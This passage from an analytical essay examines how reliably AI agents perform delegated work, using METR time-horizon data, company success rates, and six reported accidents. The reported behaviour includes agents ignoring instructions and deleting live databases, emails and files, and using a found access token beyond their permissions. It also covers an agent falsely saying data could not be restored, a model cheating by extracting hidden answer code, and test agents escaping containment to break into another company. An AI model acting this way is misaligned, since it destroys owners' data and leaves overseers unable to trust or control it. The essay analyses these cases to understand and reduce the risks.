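METR warns that any horizon estimate above 16 hours is unreliable, which puts Mythos Preview at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task set contains few very long tasks, and that the human times for these are more often guesses. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't.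 Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR has few left for finding the limit of the model's ability.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

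Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating attempts. An owner would want these attempts counted as failures, but a tester who wants to know what the model could do without cheating may prefer to exclude them.

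### From 80% to 99%

Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success "does not address reliable performance. At all." In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he notes that there are no data for 95% or 99% success. An owner who wants those figures has to extrapolate from the ones METR can measure.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to do this in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. It then behaves like a radioactive atom, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. It succeeds at half the tasks of length *T*₅₀, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. Its chance of success at length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀), so the longest task it can do with success rate *p* is

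*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5

One reason to expect AI systems to fail more often on longer tasks is that these tasks have more steps, and failing at any step ruins the whole task. An agent that noticed and repaired its mistakes would do better on long tasks than this reasoning predicts.

Ord changed his mind after Gus Hamilton, another analyst, fitted a more flexible model from the statistics of survival, the Weibull distribution. This allows the risk of failure to change as the task goes on, so the formula becomes

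*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × (ln *p* / ln 0.5)^(1/*k*)

If *k* is 1, the risk is constant and the formula is the same as before. If *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. In February 2026, Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton had found values below 1 for every model, most of them close to 0.6. For a given 50% horizon, a lower *k* means better results on very long tasks and worse results on short ones.

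For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two formulas give these results:

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant risk | Longest task, Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min |
| 90% | 1 h 31 min | 26 min |
| 99% | 9 min | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The difference would matter a great deal to the company with the database. Suppose an employee needs two minutes to check that a table is safe to delete and then delete it. The agent would get 99.8% of such jobs right under the constant-risk formula, and delete the wrong table about once in six years. It would get 97.8% right under the Weibull formula, and delete the wrong table once or twice a year.

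METR's published horizons don't clearly favour either formula. The 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon if the risk is constant and 15% under the Weibull. In the table of models, the ratio ranges from 9% to 25%. These 80% horizons are themselves estimates from a curve METR fitted, and that curve's predictions differ from those of both formulas. Ord reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull's, which would be about ten minutes for the ten-hour agent. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

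The human results give another reason to distrust the Weibull for short tasks. The people METR hired had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, and Ord gives their *k* as 0.37. With these figures, the formula implies that people fail more than 1% of the time at any task that takes them longer than a fifteenth of a second. That is not believable for skilled professionals, so a formula that describes long tasks well may still be badly wrong about short ones.

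The data that could settle the question are hard to get. By the rule of three, showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time at one task length takes about 300 independent trials without a failure. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model, but these are spread over tasks of very different lengths, and the six runs of each task are not independent. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If a bug made one task in 50 impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%.

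The rate of improvement may be easier to know than the level. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow much as the 50% and 80% horizons have. Hamilton's fits support this, because *k* has changed little from one model to the next, and if it stays the same, every horizon lengthens by the same factor. Reliability would then trail capability by a fixed delay. With a doubling time of seven months, going from an agent that can do a job half the time to one that does it 99% of the time would take about four years under constant risk, or about six under the Weibull. If horizons now double every four months, the delay shrinks to about two years or three and a half, respectively.

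That is one estimate of how long the competence gap might last for a given job, if owners hand it over as soon as agents can succeed at it half the time.

### Failures that belong to particular tasks

METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of these tasks, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

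If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only about one task in 32. They had the same result on two in three, which means much of the failure must depend on the task. Six successes in a row are still weak evidence about any single task.

This also suggests why the risk of failure seems to fall as tasks go on. Suppose half of an agent's tasks suit it badly, with a half-life of one hour, and half suit it well, with a half-life of 16 hours. The risk is constant for each kind of task. But overall, 27% of attempts fail in the first hour, 20% of the remaining attempts fail in the second, and only 7% of those remaining fail in the fifth, because by then most of the surviving attempts are at tasks that suit the agent. Ord had earlier suggested a similar explanation for the human results, that they mixed people of different ability. So a *k* below 1 doesn't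 prove that agents become steadier or correct themselves as they work.

An owner can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, and GPT-5's results suggest how much that could help. Suppose the company has nine two-hour jobs that come up every month, and the agent performs on them as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. After a few trials on a copy of the database, the company can give the agent the three jobs it always does correctly and keep the three it never does. The agent's success rate on delegated work then rises from about 50% to nearly 100%, even though the agent is no better. If the agent instead had a 50% chance of success on every job, choosing among them would not help.

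Sorting jobs this way works only if next month's job is the same as this month's. METR repeats each task exactly, but a real database changes between runs, so a job that looked safe in March may fail in April because a table was renamed. The owner also has to notice the failures. A consistent error may go unnoticed for months if the report looks plausible, because it doesn't produce the conflicting results that an erratic error would.

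### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin highlights the differences that the original paper lists: a computer scores every task, none involves interacting with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. The last difference matters most for the competence gap, because a task that lets the agent repair what it breaks can't show how it would perform when a wrong deletion is permanent.

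AI companies have begun to publish success rates for work that their own staff assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models.

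The kind of work therefore matters at least as much as the length of the task. An owner who knew only that the agent succeeds 46% of the time would trust it too little with monitoring and too much with inference code.

According to the same Russian report, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. This could bias the trend in either direction. For example, if monitoring goes from a quarter of the jobs to half, and the rest are inference code, the average success rate rises from 38.5% to 52% even though the agent is no better at either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports notable growth in monitoring and technical help, two of the kinds of work at which agents do best. But it also reports that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would pull the average down.

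In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If OpenAI did the same for the November figures, and a fifth of outcomes were uncertain, the true success rate behind a reported 46% could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The September report also counted tasks as successes when a person had stepped in, which happened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

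Failures at OpenAI have not fallen as agents have improved, because researchers use them far more. The Russian report says that the agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77% to 54%. If the number of tasks grew in line with working time over the same months, the number of failures rose about eightfold. Most of these failures presumably wasted only time and money, so the increase shows that use grew faster than reliability but does not measure harm.

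The writer Ramez Naam thinks these figures discredit forecasts based on METR's graph. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He calculates that people would predict horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI from the models' scores on general tests, which are 41 and 33 times his estimates.

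The 16-minute figure looks about right for the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate. If we take the success rate as 46% at 2 hours 50 minutes and 35% at 5 hours 40 minutes, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, METR's type of curve reaches 80% at 16 minutes and a Weibull curve reaches it at 10. But these estimates are sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If the second rate were 30% instead of 35%, they would be 36 and 24 minutes.

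Naam's comparison with METR is less convincing. The six- and nine-hour figures are extrapolated from a general index of ability, and nine hours is more than twice the highest 80% horizon in the table. METR's human times are also for skilled people new to the project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by their own specialists' speed, this alone could reduce the discrepancy from a factor of 33 or 41 to three or four. Messier work could easily account for the rest, since METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

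He also argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Changes in what researchers delegate are a bigger problem for this argument, because if they keep handing over harder two-hour jobs, the success rate could stay down even while the agents improve quickly. Google has published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to show a trend.

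The competence gap, though, depends on how often agents fail at the work people actually delegate. If researchers respond to every improvement by assigning harder jobs, agents could become much more capable without ever becoming reliable at the jobs they are given.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) offers some independent support for Naam's caution. The research group Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI ability. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

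### Work that needs judgement

The time a task takes people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model when the result can't be marked automatically. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

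Still, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can pass without being worth anyone's time to use. Both results concern a small part of AI research, so they don't show that models lack judgement in general.

Developers can improve a model's coding by letting it practise on problems that a computer marks. This is harder for tasks where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, and reliability on those tasks is harder to measure for the same reason. The company can check automatically whether its agent deleted the intended table. But it takes judgement to decide whether anyone would still have needed that table, and the company may not find out until an auditor asks for the table two years later. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update,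 expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

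## Accidents with AI agents and the authority they are given

Some companies have already lost a database in much the same way as the invented company might. Most published accidents with AI agents did limited damage, and often only one side has described what happened. But they happened in real use, where an agent's mistake can do harm before anyone can correct it.

### Six accidents

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent. He had called a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and had told the agent to show him every proposed change first (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway. Only his instructions restricted it, because Replit let the agent reach live data while it was still developing the app. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025).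 The Stack notes that Replit's guide described a rollback feature that covered databases. If Lemkin had given up after the agent's false claim, the data loss would have been permanent. Replit has since separated development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only make plans.

Early in 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, to find cheap eggs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records that he wanted only a price comparison, but Operator spent $31.43 on his credit card without the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguards required. Fowler writes in his own account, which the database also carries, that he had given Operator his logins for grocery-delivery services without thinking about the cards saved there. He could have removed the cards beforehand, but he had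 walked away from his computer by the time Operator used one, and the eggs were delivered. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and promised stricter confirmation, the NZ Herald reports.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was more careful. She tried the agent OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her main one in February 2026. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It deleted more than 200 emails. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she messaged it to stop, but couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the real inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the trial, and mentions "compaction effects".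 When a session gets too long, an agent compresses the earlier parts and can lose an instruction. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The agent only needed permission to read her email to make suggestions, but it was also able to delete it.

The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Standard, summarising that report, says the service interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Amazon disputes that AI was at fault and blames "misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. On either account, a second approver could have stopped the deletion.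 Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

The accident most like the invented company's happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a test environment when a login failed to match. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. But it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, that held the live database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

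Several people could have prevented this. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway offers narrower ones, as its employee Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed these arrangements more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway recovered the data from its own systems and now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions too.

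The evidence for the sixth accident is thinner because it comes from a Reddit post that its author later deleted. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer gave Claude Code 11 repair jobs and told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten went smoothly. The last involved clearing out an old test copy, which contained 614 folders that were really links to the live files. The agent wrote a clean-up script that removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* adds that the script protected some links but not the folders nested below them. The files could not be recovered because the script also destroyed the project's stored history and the developer had no remote backup.

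### Error, disobedience or bad access settings?

These accidents don't sort neatly into types:

| Accident | Error | Broke an instruction | Goal nobody set | More access than the job needed | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | Yes | No sign | Yes | Yes |
| Operator | Yes | Yes, a built-in rule | Possibly: buying, not comparing | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenClaw | Probably | Yes | No sign | Yes | Unclear |
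| Kiro | Disputed | None reported | No sign | Yes, according to Amazon | Service restored |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes | Possibly: an unrelated repair | Yes | Yes |
| 48,218 files | Yes | Yes, by accident | No sign | Yes | No |

Agents that break an instruction can fail in very different ways. Yue's agent had probably lost the instruction before it started deleting. The agent that destroyed the 48,218 files seems to have been trying to follow its instruction, since its script had safeguards for the links. The PocketOS agent came closest to disobeying, but Abdelwahab suggests that an agent may not register that a volume is keeping a business running. If this agent didn't, its breach was also partly an error.

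Too much access is the only cause that appears in every row. That is partly hindsight, because an agent can only damage what it can reach, so every accident involves access that its owner later regrets. A fairer test is whether the job needed the access. Comparing prices doesn't require a credit card, and routine work on a test system doesn't require permission to delete a live database. Kiro is a harder case, because its engineers did want it to change the environment.

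Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any tool, or with a person typing commands. The setting did make the deletion possible, but a tool that chose a less drastic repair would have done no harm with the same permissions. A careless access setting is one way of giving an agent too much authority, so Amazon's explanation is compatible with the competence gap.

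After these accidents, Replit, Railway and Amazon each changed what an agent could reach, how soon its actions took effect, or who had to approve them, without waiting for a better model. This fits the view that restricting authority is the quickest remedy, though Railway had little choice, since it doesn't make the model its customer was using.

### Skill without restraint

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026).

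The agents did something difficult and did it well, but they should not have done it at all, so clumsiness doesn't explain this case as it might explain the lost emails. Whether this is a competence gap depends partly on whether reliability includes restraint, and there is a good case that it does. A builder who knocks through the neighbour's wall to finish a kitchen on time has not done the job properly, however skilled the work. Rabanser and colleagues count broken rules in their safety score for the same reason.

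But a competence gap also requires authority, and OpenAI had not given its agents permission to attack another company, so it could not have closed the gap by withdrawing that permission. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the break-in was misalignment if the agents knew they were going beyond the limits. Otherwise it was closer to a mistake, although a much more dangerous one than the egg purchase.

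Anthropic has used "misalignment" in both a narrow and a broad sense. Its description of Claude Code's auto mode separates misalignment, which it says canonically means that an agent pursues a goal of its own, from overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. In its example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), and the agent deletes the shared copies when the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic says in the same description that it doesn't currently see misalignment in practice. Yet when it reclassified its own models' break-ins as misalignment, one of the two kinds it named was recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task, which sounds much like overeagerness. Two companies using different senses of the word could describe the same behaviour and report different numbers of misaligned agents.

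The choice of word matters most for predicting whether the danger will pass. Accidents like the one with the 48,218 files should become rarer as agents get better at understanding the systems they work on. There is less reason to expect restraint to improve on its own, and a more skilful agent that lacks restraint does more harm.

### What agents do without asking

Accident reports leave out all the times nothing went wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* gives a partial picture of how agents are used overall. Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 actions that agents performed through the company's public interface. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

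That is still about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, and a small share of actions can account for most of the risk, as with the invented agent's table deletions.

Claude also had to judge each action without seeing its full context. Whether a deletion can be reversed depends on the backups, so Lemkin got his data back but the developer on Reddit did not. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of work. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when no one was.

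Anthropic takes experienced users' frequent interruptions of Claude Code as a sign that they are still supervising it. It argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, and considers it more important that someone is in a position to intervene. Many of the interruptions do look like supervision. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

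Interruption works when an agent goes wrong gradually, over many small steps, but these accidents happened too quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and the 48,218 files were gone in under two minutes, so a person watching would have had little chance to step in. Yue noticed what was happening but couldn't stop it in time. To guard against a single destructive command, an owner needs to require either approval beforehand or a delay afterwards, such as Railway's 48 hours.

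An agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This is a safeguard when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but the agent that deleted the 48,218 files apparently did not do so until afterwards.

Another approach is to ask people only about the actions that need judgement. Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's database, now uses a classifier to review actions that are not covered by a list of permitted commands or by an isolated environment. The company says the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. People might take each question more seriously if there were fewer of them, although in experiments people also relaxed when a machine seldom failed.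 Cursor's figures do not show how many harmful actions the classifier let through.

### What accident reports cannot show

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells AI security products, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. We can't tell from this count how dangerous agents are, because the rate of damage depends on how many actions they took. It would be about one in 5,300 if they took a million actions, and about one in 53 million if they took ten billion.

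OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and none reached the highest severity level, IT Brief UK reports. That is reassuring about the worst outcomes inside one company, provided that the monitor would have recognised them. The number of runs can't be used to turn Cyera's count into a rate, because that count covers other agents, doing different work for different owners.

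Many accidents probably never become public. Robotaxi companies have to report even trivial contact, but all six of these accidents became public because somebody chose to talk. Lemkin, Yue and Crane posted on X, Fowler wrote a column, the developer posted on Reddit, and Amazon employees spoke to the Financial Times. Yue's post drew nearly ten million views. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a much less famous Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that Railway's own agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and a disk with about 400 MB of backups, then set up an empty replacement. Nobody replied to the post. Abdelwahab says that Railway's agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review, so either the check was missing at the time, it failed, or the customer approved the deletion without realising it.

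These reports also cannot show whether agents are becoming safer. The number of accidents can rise while the rate falls, as with Waymo's crashes. Reports could also become more common only because journalists had started looking for accidents.

The causes are uncertain too. Futurism notes that Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. Such explanations can be wrong. Lemkin's agent, for example, wrongly told him that he couldn't restore his data. People may also have reasons to shift the blame. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it.

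Surveys reach people whose problems never make the news. In December 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask Claude users about their hopes and worries, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%, though each person could raise several concerns. The unreliability category includes false statements, invented citations and the effort of checking, so it is mainly about bad answers, and the survey doesn't measure how often agents do damage. It does suggest that ignorance is not the main reason people trust agents too much, since many users know that AI is unreliable, as did Yue, who worked on AI safety.

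### 802 developers who doubled their output

The best evidence against the idea that people are trusting agents too early comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. Ten months later, the average developer submitted 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

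The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so about nine times as many went without any human review. The share that got a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, although mistakes should have become more common if the company had given its agents too much authority. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Unlike the accident reports, this study measured how often errors occurred, and it found no sign that they became more frequent as people became less involved.

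The number of reversals must still have nearly tripled, because the company was making about three times as many changes. But most reversals take little effort, and the company presumably gained far more from the extra work than it lost by undoing some of it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less human review of AI-written code in open-source AI projects as well. Across 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that AI had helped to write. The gap disappeared after correcting for how much each contributor submitted. Similarly, at He and colleagues' company, people were no less likely to review an AI-written change than another change by the same developer in the same month. People seem to have cut back on reviewing in general rather than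 on reviewing AI's work in particular. In the most extreme cases, those of contributors who run fleets of agents, people reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests, but they had reviewed only about 50% before these contributors used agents.

He and colleagues warn that their measures could miss service outages, defects that take longer than two weeks to appear, and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most, so other companies may not do as well.

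More basically, counts of reversed pull requests cover only proposals, which someone can test before they take effect and usually undo afterwards. The PocketOS agent sent a command straight to the cloud host, and a deletion like that would not appear in such a count. An agent could therefore be reliable enough to write nearly all of a company's code but not reliable enough to be given a token that can delete the company's database.

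## Whether the gap is a separate risk, and whether it could be catastrophic

So far, accidents with AI agents have mostly hurt one owner and that owner's customers, far less than the harm to humanity that concerns Shah and colleagues. But an ordinary mistake could do far more damage if thousands of copies of a model made it at once, if it happened during a military crisis, or if it led a developer to judge a dangerous system safe and release it.

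### The same mistake in many places at once

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a database agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of deleting the live database in a given year. On average, ten companies a year lose their data. If the failures are independent, the number will be between 4 and 17 in about 97 years out of 100, and the chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. But if all the agents run on one model, and a single fault has a 1% chance each year of making every agent delete its database, then on average no company loses data in 99 years out of 100, and every company does in the other year.

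The average is ten failures a year either way, but the harm can be very different. Suppose data-recovery specialists can help 20 companies a year. A company they help loses $100,000, and a company they can't reach loses $10 million. Independent failures cost about $1 million a year. The shared fault costs about $98 million a year on average, because 980 companies get no help when it occurs. In the formula for expected harm, exposure and the error rate are the same in both cases, but severity is nearly 100 times higher with the shared fault. No company could tell from its own agent's record whether it faced independent failures or a shared fault.

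Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

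The questions may explain part of this. An accurate model gets only the hardest questions wrong, and those may each have one especially tempting wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the true answer, and the study will count that as a shared error.

Evidence from programming doesn't depend on tempting options. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found substantial shared failure. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. As models improve, errors could therefore become rarer but more likely to happen together.

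Shared errors also make taking a vote among several models less effective. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

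The argument is weakest on timing. A shared fault causes damage everywhere at once only if it has a common trigger, such as a model update or a piece of news that every trading agent reads. But 1,000 companies have different databases with different table names, so the same fault may strike them at different times. If it strikes one company in January and the next in March, the first can warn the others and the supplier can correct every copy.

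Such triggers occur in ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but engineers had to repair many of the machines by hand. The damage was far greater than the loss of a database, but the world recovered. The 2010 Flash Crash similarly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value, but only briefly.

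A catastrophe would also require the damage to be hard to reverse. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses mathematical models, with made-up parameters, to argue that redundancy, detection and reversibility reduce only the independent part of the risk. That seems too strong for databases, since 1,000 companies with working backups could all restore their data. The claim is more plausible where failures interact, as when many trading agents sell at once and drive down the price for all of them.

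There is little direct evidence from AI agents in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by independent experts for policymakers, says evidence of correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems is limited.

### Decisions that leave no time to check

A single error could be much worse than 1,000 lost databases if it led to a missile launch. An army might use AI in such a decision because people can't analyse the data fast enough. The system could misread something unusual, and the officer in charge, with only minutes to decide, might accept its reading and order a launch. The other side might then respond to the launch as an attack.

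Even if a warning system were extremely reliable, most of its alarms would be false, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system examines ten suspicious events a day and wrongly reports an attack for one in a million. It will raise a false alarm about once in 270 years. If real attacks come once in 1,000 years, nearly four alarms in five will be false, so an officer should doubt any alarm. But in a 20-year career, the officer would see the system correctly dismiss about 73,000 events and would have a 93% chance of never seeing a false alarm. The experiments on supervision suggest that such an officer would come to trust the system.

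In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He also distrusted the system because it was new. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. An officer with a more reliable system might have been less suspicious.

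People have a little more time to respond when infrastructure fails, but they still have to know that something is wrong. In August 2003 the alarm software in an Ohio power company's control room stopped working without alerting the operators. They didn't realise that lines were failing, and a blackout spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

These cases show what unreliable software can do, but the technology was much older, and the evidence about AI is more indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Little was at stake in that task, and an officer deciding whether to launch a missile would surely try harder. But trying harder doesn't help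 much without time or information, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had only about a minute.

The report also predicts that competition will weaken safeguards. Operators who believe that adopting AI early will give them a lasting advantage have a reason to give it access to critical systems before developing costly protections. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that caution slows adoption offers little reassurance here, because they left military AI out of their analysis.

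The argument is weakest where it moves from a wrong recommendation to a catastrophe. Several people may have to accept a false alarm before anyone launches a weapon, and a mistaken launch leads to a wider war only if the other side retaliates. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still select the information those people see, but they could reject a false alarm, as Petrov did. An AI error that causes a blackout may also fall short of catastrophe, since most blackouts end within days. Armies publish little about how often their AI systems fail, so any estimate of this risk is largely guesswork.

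### Safety research that looks right and is wrong

AI developers increasingly use AI agents to study whether the next model will be safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could end in disaster even if the agents are honestly trying to help. In their scenario, the agents produce convincing research with mistakes that neither they nor their human reviewers notice, and the developer confidently releases a misaligned model. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but here the first clear sign might be the harm the model causes.

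One mistake Bowkis and colleagues describe is counting related evidence as independent. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose the developer starts with even odds, and each paper's test would miss a scheming model half the time. If the tests are independent, ten good results cut the chance of scheming to about one in 1,000. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how models work, and a scheming model would pass every test if that assumption were wrong. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of scheming is still about one in 11. A hundred more papers based on the same assumption would barely change it.

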